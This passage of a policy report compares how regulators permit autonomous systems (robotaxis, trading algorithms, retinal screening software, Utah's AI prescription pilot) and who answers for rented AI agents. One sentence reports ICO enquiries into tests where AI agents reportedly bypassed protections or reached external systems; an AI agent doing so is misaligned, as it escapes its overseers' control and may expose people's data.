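Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and played them a video from the car. The DMV later said that the officials neither saw the dragging nor heard about it, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In its report of January 2024, the firm concluded that staff had intended to disclose the dragging by playing the video, that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it, and that nobody in the room had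 described the dragging aloud.

Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty over incomplete crash reports. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

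The software fault was serious, but Cruise could correct it. The disclosure failure did more damage because the DMV cannot independently check what a robotaxi's sensors recorded or why the software pulled the car over. Cruise's cars stayed on the road for three weeks while the regulator relied on an incomplete account. Britain's information offences are aimed at this situation, but the one with a 14-year maximum sentence would not fit exactly. It requires the concealment to come before the injury, so it would apply only if a second person had been hurt in the same way after Cruise's meeting with the DMV.

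A company that runs an invoice agent would hold even more of the evidence about a failure than Cruise did about its crash. The crash had a victim, emergency crews and possible witnesses on the street. If an agent paid the wrong supplier, the only record of why might be in logs that belong to the deployer or the developer.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's analysis of its miles through June 2026 found that its cars were involved in injury crashes at a rate 82% lower than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. If human drivers on the same roads had, for example, 4 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's rate would be 0.72. Over 270 million miles, Waymo's cars would have about 194 injury crashes, compared with 1,080 for human drivers.

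Waymo's crashes are easier to count than those of human drivers. Federal rules require the company to report crashes, and it counts them regardless of fault. Its researchers have to estimate the human crash rate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo described their method in a peer-reviewed 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles. They took police crash records and mileage estimates for the places where Waymo operates, kept only the relevant vehicles and road types, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also adjusted the human rate upward because people often don't report minor crashes to the police.

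The last step affects the result because federal researchers estimate that police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. If the 82% figure includes an adjustment of that size, removing it would lower the figure to about 74%. Waymo's advantage would be smaller but still large.

The comparison has other limits that are harder to quantify. Waymo employs the analysts, chooses the benchmark and decides where and in what weather its cars drive. The human average includes old cars without modern brakes and drivers who should not have been on the road. The 2025 comparison covered only surface streets and excluded freeways. The total also pools several versions of the software, so the three-year average can look good even if a recent update made the driving worse. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison because, at the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three over that distance.

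Insurance data provide some support. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Insurers have money at stake in counting claims correctly, but Waymo staff co-wrote that study too.

None of this directly answers the British question of whether a driverless car is as safe as a careful and competent driver, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for such drivers. Waymo has tried to model one. In 2022 its researchers simulated 16 situations from real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and compared the company's software with an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the road. The software avoided 12 of the crashes and the imaginary driver avoided 10. The comparison is the right one, but the evidence is thin because the difference is only two crashes and Waymo designed the simulation.

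### The freeway restriction

In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, concluding that the company's driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get round a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars slow or hold back the traffic behind them.

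Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), so they would not add to the crash count behind the 82% figure. That figure and the hazard warning can both be right, because a fleet can have few crashes overall and still handle one situation badly. In a closed lane where people are working, the first collision could easily be fatal.

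The DMV had already imposed restrictions on Waymo after its cars drove into construction zones in May, and Waymo had taken corrective action. TechCrunch reported that the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June to stop them from entering highway construction zones. A recall of a fleet like this usually means updating the software rather than bringing the cars in for repair. The incidents in November suggest that the update did not fully solve the problem, which is a reason not to treat a recall as proof of a repair. Late in November, Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two recalls on the same day and had no fix yet for one of them.

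The restriction shows that a regulator can precisely narrow a permission when its limits are clearly defined. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV applied it to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, so Waymo cannot keep testing driverless cars on freeways while it works on the fault. Its cars could still use city streets. The ban took effect on 11 November, six days before the DMV announced it, and will last until Waymo shows that its corrective action works.

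California's order applies only in that state, but Waymo paused its freeway service everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). One state's regulator had a national effect mainly because a single company runs the whole fleet on the same driving system. A rented invoice agent, by contrast, would have many separate deployers.

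It's harder to say how much the approval process contributed to Waymo's low crash rate. Cruise held the same kinds of DMV permits, but the two companies were not equally safe or equally frank, and the DMV learned about the differences mostly after the cars were on the road. California's record is therefore better evidence for the value of the power to restrict and suspend permits than for regulators' ability to predict from an application what a fleet will do.

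### Ships with a master ashore

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has been writing a code for maritime autonomous surface ships. The code is meant for cargo ships and sets goals such as safe navigation and reliable communication with shore. The country whose flag a ship flies decides whether its design meets them. Under the timetable that the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed in 2025, a voluntary code was due to be adopted in May 2026. A mandatory code is to follow by July 2030 and take effect in January 2032. Until then, countries can approve ships under their own rules.

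The IMO has kept the human master, the person in command of a ship. A joint working group of its committees agreed that every autonomous ship should have a master, however advanced its technology. The master need not be aboard but must be able to intervene. One master may command several ships at once under certain conditions, and several masters may take turns during a voyage if only one is in charge at a time. This is much closer to the FAA's remote pilot than to the British car with no driver. This may be partly because so much of maritime law assigns duties specifically to the master, from rescuing people at sea to dealing with port authorities.

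Autonomous ships have little operating record. The best known, the Norwegian electric container ship Yara Birkeland, began commercial service in 2022 with a crew aboard so that its operators could test the autonomous systems on a short coastal route. A few ships on fixed routes provide too little data for an accident rate that can be compared with Waymo's.

### What an invoice agent has in common with a robotaxi

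Approval of driverless cars has worked best where people could see the harm, the company could measure its exposure in miles driven, and there was a human accident rate to compare with. The manufacturer's invoice agent meets some of these conditions better than others.

Wrong payments are harder to notice than a driverless car's mistakes because no bystanders see them. A driver filmed the Waymo car at the traffic break and posted the video, and construction crews tend to notice a robotaxi in their closed lane. A supplier who is paid too little will probably complain, but one who is paid twice has a reason to keep quiet. A regulator that waited for complaints would therefore hear about underpayments but miss many duplicate payments. It would need somebody to check a random sample of payments, including those that nobody has questioned.

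Exposure is easier to measure, and the agent may even have an advantage here because its log can record every invoice it handles, while the human mileage in Waymo's comparison is an estimate. But invoices vary in size and risk. An agent that pays ten thousand routine bills correctly and then sends one large payment to a fraudster has a very low error rate despite the large loss. A useful record would include the amount of money paid as well as the number of payments, and would separate familiar suppliers from new ones, much as the DMV separated freeways from city streets.

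Regulators don't yet have a usable human baseline for clerical work. Police forces have collected crash reports for decades, under broadly common definitions, and drivers could not opt out of being counted. Companies do not report their clerks' mistakes to anyone, and many have never measured them. A manufacturer could build its own baseline by auditing a few thousand invoices that its clerks paid before it began using the agent, which would take an auditor some weeks. It would have to do this before the clerks move to other work, and the result would cover only that company's invoices. To judge the same agent across a thousand companies, a regulator would need them all to define errors in the same way and hand over their figures, and no law currently requires either.

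## Trading and medical software already allowed to decide alone

Software already trades shares and diagnoses an eye disease without a person checking each decision, and Utah is testing whether it can renew prescriptions this way. These are closer precedents for an invoice agent than robotaxis are, because the regulator must control software rather than a vehicle. Financial regulators put duties on the firm that runs the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises particular medical products, and Utah relaxes some of its licensing rules for named companies.

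### Limits on the trading firm

A broker's computers can send thousands of orders a second, too many for anyone to approve one by one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addressed this in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010).

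The rule requires automatic checks before an order goes out. A broker must set a credit or capital limit for each customer and for itself, and its systems must block orders that would take the total over the limit. They must also block orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC lets the broker choose the amounts. If a broker has set itself a limit of $50 million and already has $48 million at stake, its systems should refuse a $3 million order, even if nobody understands the algorithm that produced it.

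At least once a year, the broker must review how well these controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Britain's senior managers regime also holds named executives accountable, but for whole areas of a firm's business. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate. FINRA also requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register, which may mean they need a qualification, but the algorithms themselves don't need a permit.

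EU rules under the MiFID II directive, which took effect in January 2018, deal more closely with how a firm develops its software. The firm must test an algorithm away from the live market before deploying it or changing it substantially, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The algorithm then starts within preset limits, such as the value of its orders and the number of venues it uses. The firm also needs a kill function to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. Staff must monitor trading as it happens, with alerts that arrive within five seconds. Another control switches off a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on.

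Every year the firm's risk managers write a self-assessment of its algorithms and controls. Internal auditors, if the firm has any, check it, and senior management approves it. The firm must tell its national regulator that it trades by algorithm, and the regulator can ask for details of the firm's strategies, limits and tests.

Neither American nor European rules require a regulator to approve each trading algorithm. A firm can therefore correct a fault the same day, which is an advantage in a fast market. But a new version can also start trading before anyone outside the firm has examined it.

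### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after the market access rule began to apply, its order router sent a large number of unintended orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

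1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted how many shares had already been traded and didn't retest the rest. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders after it had filled a customer's request.
2. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and no second technician checked the work.
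3. From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
4. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and sent out order after order for requests that Knight had already filled.
5. Staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too.
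6. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. From 212 customer orders, the router had made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and about $3.15 billion in short positions. It lost more than $460 million getting out of them, or roughly $10 million for each minute of the failure. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of the loss, so it can't have added much to Knight's incentive to be careful.

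Knight's router had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones, and the firm had no overall capital limit that automatically blocked further orders. The account where the unwanted positions piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block further orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had also given its staff no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, and their actions made the failure worse.

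In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still counted it as a violation. A correctly worded certificate would probably not have prevented the failure, because the reviews behind it had never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Compliance staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked.

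Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Waymo's first attempt to keep its cars out of construction zones was similarly narrow.

The failure is evidence for hard limits and against relying on certificates. The market access rule already required a firm-wide limit that blocked orders, and a working limit would have reduced the loss even if nobody knew about Power Peg. The equivalent for an invoice agent is a nightly cap enforced by the bank, because a cap written only into the agent's instructions could fail along with the agent.

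### A diagnosis that no clinician checks

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It was the first medical device allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery photograph the patient's eyes with a specified camera. The software reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that they should be tested again in 12 months. If the pictures aren't good enough, it gives no result.

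The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy. It didn't cover other eye diseases, and the instructions warned against testing some patients, including those with persistent loss of vision. These limits are about as tight as those in Skydio's waiver, although they apply to patients and equipment rather than airspace.

Abràmoff and colleagues, some of them from the company, reported the main trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and finalized the software before the trial began. The trial judged the software against grades from experts at an independent centre in Wisconsin, who examined more detailed images of the same eyes without knowing the software's results. This was a stronger test than checking whether the software agreed with the patient's own doctor.

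The trial had complete results for 819 people. Of the 198 with more than mild disease, the software detected 173, a sensitivity of 87.4%. Of the 621 without it, the software cleared 556, a specificity of 89.5%. Adjusted for how the trial recruited patients, the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%, both above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance.

The two kinds of error have different consequences. The software sent 65 people to a specialist unnecessarily, where a human would have corrected the mistake. It told 25 people with significant disease to come back in a year. In ordinary use nobody would look at their images in the meantime, so the approval removes the human check in these cases. The FDA accepted that risk for a disease that usually progresses slowly, and many people with diabetes don't get the recommended eye tests at all.

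Later evidence supports the argument about access. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist completed their eye exam. The FDA has since cleared competing products, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022, and American insurers have had a billing code for such tests since 2021. Use grew slowly at first, and Wu and colleagues (2023) counted about 15,000 US insurance claims for AI retinopathy tests up to mid-2023.

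The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said that it accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. A doctor who uses the test therefore doesn't have to answer for an image they never read. The maker can reasonably accept this responsibility because it controls the software and its insurer can work from the error rate measured in the trial.

### Approving software changes in advance

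The FDA uses predetermined change control plans to approve a defined range of future changes along with the original product. Retesting every improvement from the beginning would be slow, but letting the maker change anything would make the original trial meaningless. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later.

In a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose the maker of a retinal test wants to support a second camera. Its plan might require testing on images from 300 new patients, graded by independent experts, and a sensitivity of at least 87%. The maker can release the update without another application only if the software passes. Detecting a different disease would normally be outside the plan and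 need a new submission.

This method is more precise than the upgrade terms in Skydio's waiver, because the FDA approves the test as well as the change. But the maker still runs the test, and the method works only if the test measures what matters. For example, a developer of invoice agents could agree to replace its AI model only after the new one had correctly handled several thousand past invoices. The developer would learn little from that test about the emails the agent writes to suppliers, which the same update could also change.

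### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

A licensed professional normally decides whether to renew a prescription. Since 2024 Utah has had an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can relax state rules for one AI product for a limited time, if the agency responsible for those rules agrees. Doctronic, which offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors, obtained such an agreement for prescription renewals. The parties signed it in October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026. The published text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), still has "draft" in its title.

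The agreement lets the AI authorise a renewal and send it to a pharmacist. If Doctronic keeps to the terms, the state's licensing division promises not to treat this as unlicensed practice. The division also counts the AI as meeting several duties of a telehealth provider if it follows the approved steps, and excuses it from producing a medical record for each patient. The division won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient.

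That last promise seems to conflict with what the state tells the public. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that every prescription is issued under the licence of an overseeing doctor, and that the licensing standards "are untouched". Yet the state has agreed not to enforce some of those standards against a doctor who only lends a name. An American remote pilot, by contrast, must be able to direct the drone. Once the AI sends renewals before a doctor has seen them, the named doctor's responsibility could be largely nominal. Patients could still sue, because the agreement leaves their legal remedies intact.

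#### What the AI may renew

Doctronic's AI may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. Its list of nearly 200 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, and excludes controlled substances. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the pilot also excludes drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring, but the list includes the thyroid drug levothyroxine, for which doctors normally order periodic blood tests. The AI is supposed to ask whether the patient has had the appropriate tests, which is a weaker safeguard than excluding the drug. The office has since removed two drugs from the list, butalbital and flecainide.

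To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

Much depends on whether the patient's answers are complete. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the health record held by the patient's regular provider. The office's later list of contract changes doesn't include such a condition.

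#### Removing the doctor in stages

The signed agreement reduces human review in three steps.

| Phase | Cases covered | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

At first, the doctor checks the AI's work before it takes effect, then checks it afterward, and finally reviews only a small part of it. The office later tightened the first phase. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions and the office's approval before it can advance, so a good record on blood pressure drugs can't move antidepressants to phase 2.

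The agreement requires a doctor to review every case in phase 2 of Doctronic's Utah pilot, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10%.

The agreement also names the measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. If doctors find no serious errors in the 250 renewals of phase 1, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases. At 100,000 renewals a year, that would be 1,200 serious errors. After 1,250 reviews with no serious errors, the upper limit would drop to about 0.24%, or 240 errors a year, so the second phase matters more than the first for detecting rare harm.

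#### Insurance, reports and the power to stop

The office says its agreements require companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to insure themselves. Medical Economics reported in January that Doctronic had obtained malpractice cover. However, the signed agreement has no insurance clause. It requires adequate financial resources and compliance with any further safeguards the office prescribes, and the insurance requirement may apply through those terms.

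Doctronic must report every month on how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also include a random sample of cases with personal details removed, and report any harm it learns of. These duties are much stronger than those in Skydio's waiver. But the company supplies the evidence, and it may never hear about a patient who becomes ill and goes to a different doctor. State law requires the office to audit participants while their agreements are in force. The office can also end an agreement at any time, for any reason.

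Utah can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that, technically, neither federal nor state law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's permission therefore depends partly on the FDA, which is not a party to the agreement, choosing not to intervene.

#### The doctors' objections

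The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and on 20 April 2026 urged the state to suspend it immediately. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps renewing without being reassessed may stay on an outdated or inferior treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The doctor's approval addresses the concern about immediate danger, but not the board's objection to what comes next. The board's protest did change the process, because the board has since set up a working group that reviews new proposals with the office.

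Other critics focused on the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the call for suspension. The American College of Physicians objected in June to renewals without a doctor's review at the time, and argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI is safe to work independently. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient. She also warned that vendors may change a tool significantly after approval with less scrutiny than it first received. The FDA's change plans address that risk directly, and in more detail than anything in Doctronic's agreement.

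#### Results so far

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where doctors disagreed with its AI, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

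In the five-month figures TechTarget reported, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. They thought 31% of the cases passed to them had not needed a doctor.

Out of 1,000 requests, that means the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and doctors would have wanted more information about 65 of them. In phase 2, those 65 prescriptions would go to the pharmacy first. Many would probably be harmless, since a doctor can want a test result without having found a mistake. The more serious limitation is that the doctors judged each case on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a drug or the AI asked a poor question, the doctor and the AI could agree and both be wrong. The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by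 taking separate, better images.

*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that Utah had approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. Legion Health and August AI now also have refill agreements. Nolla Health may use AI to diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams, which goes beyond continuing a treatment that a doctor has already chosen. Doctronic's initial 12 months ended in October, and any extension needed a new decision by the office. The published results come from phase 1, when a doctor checked every renewal, so they don't yet show how the AI performs without that check.

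### The proposed federal sandbox

The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create a similar programme at federal level. AI developers could obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Under the bill as introduced, a waiver would last two years and could be renewed four times. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme, and the agency responsible for each rule would review applications to waive it.

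The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by the end of its current term in early January 2027. It could matter for medical software, where Utah's permission covers only state law. It would do little for an invoice agent, because there is usually no rule to waive. Waivers under the bill could last up to ten years, while an initial agreement in Utah can't exceed 12 months. A long waiver gives a company more reason to invest, but it makes regular reporting and the power to withdraw permission more important.

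### Where a general-purpose agent departs

The trading and medical cases have a narrow task, a result that somebody can measure, and a named firm that answers for the software.

| | Share trading | IDx-DR | Doctronic's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may do | Send orders within the firm's limits | Report on one disease | Renew a listed drug or involve a doctor |
| How errors show up | Breached limits and unwanted positions | Comparison with expert grading | Review by a doctor |
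| What the regulator permits | A firm's trading, under rules | A product for a stated use | A temporary exception for one company |
| Who answers | The broker | The manufacturer | The company, with a doctor named on each renewal |

A general-purpose agent differs from them first in how many things it can do. When the manufacturer's agent decides whether to pay or hold an invoice, its choice is about as narrow as Doctronic's. When it writes to a supplier, it could accept a higher price, promise early payment or disclose something confidential. A regulator could approve the payment decisions and require a person to send the letters, or limit the agent to standard wording. Either restriction would make the agent easier to test but less useful, because much of the reason for buying one is that it can handle unexpected cases.

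It is easier to measure whether an agent pays invoices correctly than whether it prescribes correctly. An auditor can often tell whether a payment was right from the contract, the order and the delivery record, without relying on the agent's own account. This kind of check is closer to the IDx-DR trial than to Utah's agreement rates. An agent that negotiates with customers is much harder to assess, because two competent employees might handle the same complaint differently and both do it well.

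The trading rules also depend on having a single point where a limit can be applied. Every order has to pass through the broker before it reaches the exchange, and most of a manufacturer's payments have to pass through its bank. An agent that changes personnel files, customer accounts and contracts acts through many systems, and the company would have to build a separate check into each. Money is easy to add up, but no obvious total would show that an agent had altered too many records, or the wrong ones.

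Responsibility is the hardest part of these precedents to apply to a rented agent. Digital Diagnostics and Doctronic are responsible for software they develop themselves, so they can investigate an error and change the product. A manufacturer that rents an agent can limit the agent's payments and check its work, but it can't promise a regulator how the developer will test the next model. The developer would have to join the application, as the FDA's change plans in effect require. It could do so for a version that only pays invoices, with fixed connections and agreed tests. None of these precedents supports approving a general-purpose agent for any use its customers choose.

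## Who answers for an AI agent under existing law

A company that rents an AI agent has little control over the underlying model but may still be held responsible for what it does. Courts and regulators have so far rarely excused companies that blame their software. Some legal scholars have reservations about that result because the company may have had no way of knowing the software would fail.

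### Autonomy as an excuse

The joint statement of 30 October 2026 outlines "how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents", according to the DRCF announcement. It comes from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, took the statement as a reminder that the law still applies to agents, and especially to the firms that offer them to consumers.

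The DRCF letter to ministers followed on 16 November. In a passage Loosemore quotes, the regulators complained that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". A regulator with a power of approval would have less need to complain because firms would have to talk to it first, as a drone company must talk to the FAA before flying beyond visual line of sight.

The ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said on 8 October that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, in some of which agents had reportedly bypassed protections or reached external systems. These are only enquiries, and the ICO has found nobody in breach (Neely, 2026,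 *AI agents*).

On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on how companies that build or use agents comply with data protection law. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document on six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions. The document is not binding, but the answers will inform a statutory code that the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the questions cover specifics such as tamper-evident logs and six-part identifiers for agents. A deployer can therefore be sure that it is responsible but not yet know what would satisfy the ICO.

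In March 2026 the CMA published guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents, as the law firm TLT reported. According to Reed Smith, another law firm, the CMA expects people to review an agent's performance regularly, including its pricing information and how it handles refunds and complaints. If the results break the law, the business must promptly correct how the agent works. These reviews happen after the agent has acted, so on this reading a shop could let an agent grant or refuse refunds with no human operator, provided somebody checks its work.

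In finance, new legal duties could also arise after an agent's launch. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA noted some agent products may need authorisation from the start, while others may evolve in ways that bring them within regulation. A budgeting agent that begins to move money between accounts would be an example, and the firm would have to notice the change itself.

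### When a company blames the software

The best-known ruling on this point concerns the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

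In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected the argument. The tribunal found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

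The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information and took no actions. More importantly, the tribunal applied a test of reasonable care, and Air Canada lost partly because it offered no good evidence that it had taken precautions. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, which is a different defence from blaming the software.

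The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. The tax authority used a risk-scoring system to select claims for investigation, with nationality among its inputs, and wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment. Reed and colleagues write that the authority argued in its defence that no human had personally decided to discriminate, and that the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument. The document they cite is the regulator's advice on later legislation, so the exact form of the defence is uncertain. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

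Officials reviewed the Dutch claims that the system selected, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no explanation of why a claim had scored as high-risk. A human was therefore formally involved but could not judge the basis for the score.

European law also limits the opposite excuse, that a human made the final decision. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the loan decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid these restrictions by adding a clerk who nearly always follows the score. The rule would matter for an agent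 that handles loan applications, but rarely for one that pays companies' invoices.

An agent may also commit its deployer to a bad contract. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law on automated contracting, which makes the user of a system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The manufacturer would probably have to pay a 3% price rise that its invoice agent accepted, but if the agent agreed to ten times the usual price, the supplier should almost certainly have realised that something was wrong. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

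### The argument from knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues accept that regulators can hold deployers responsible for agents, but they argue that the usual justification no longer works well. Regulation assumes that a company can foresee the risks of its activities, take measures against them and explain any failure. They draw on the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only if one organisation has the knowledge and the ability to control the risk at the same time.

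With a rented agent, the developer and the deployer each have only part of that knowledge and control. There may also be an integrator between them, which adapts the model for a trade such as accounting (Reed and colleagues call this party the "deployer"). The manufacturer may not know about a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential or has not discovered it. Some risks arise only when the parts work together, so nobody could have reported them beforehand.

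An employer also answers for staff whom it can't fully predict, which is a reason to treat agents the same way. Reed and colleagues reply that agents are harder to predict than employees because they don't reason as people do. An agent can mistake a correlation for a cause, or accept risks that its deployer never would. Its explanation of a decision may sound plausible but have no connection with how it reached that decision. Legal responsibility for employees' mistakes or faulty machines isn't always a good parallel either. Reed and colleagues stress that this responsibility depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the company took.

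The paper's most useful point may be that companies have an incentive not to monitor their agents closely. Monitoring produces detailed evidence of a company's own breaches, and a company that does very little of it can plausibly plead ignorance. Monitoring required by one regulator can also expose a firm to action by another. For example, a bank that finds bias while checking its software for the FCA may have documented a breach of data protection law. An approval scheme would have to reward companies for finding faults, or at least make it an offence not to look for them.

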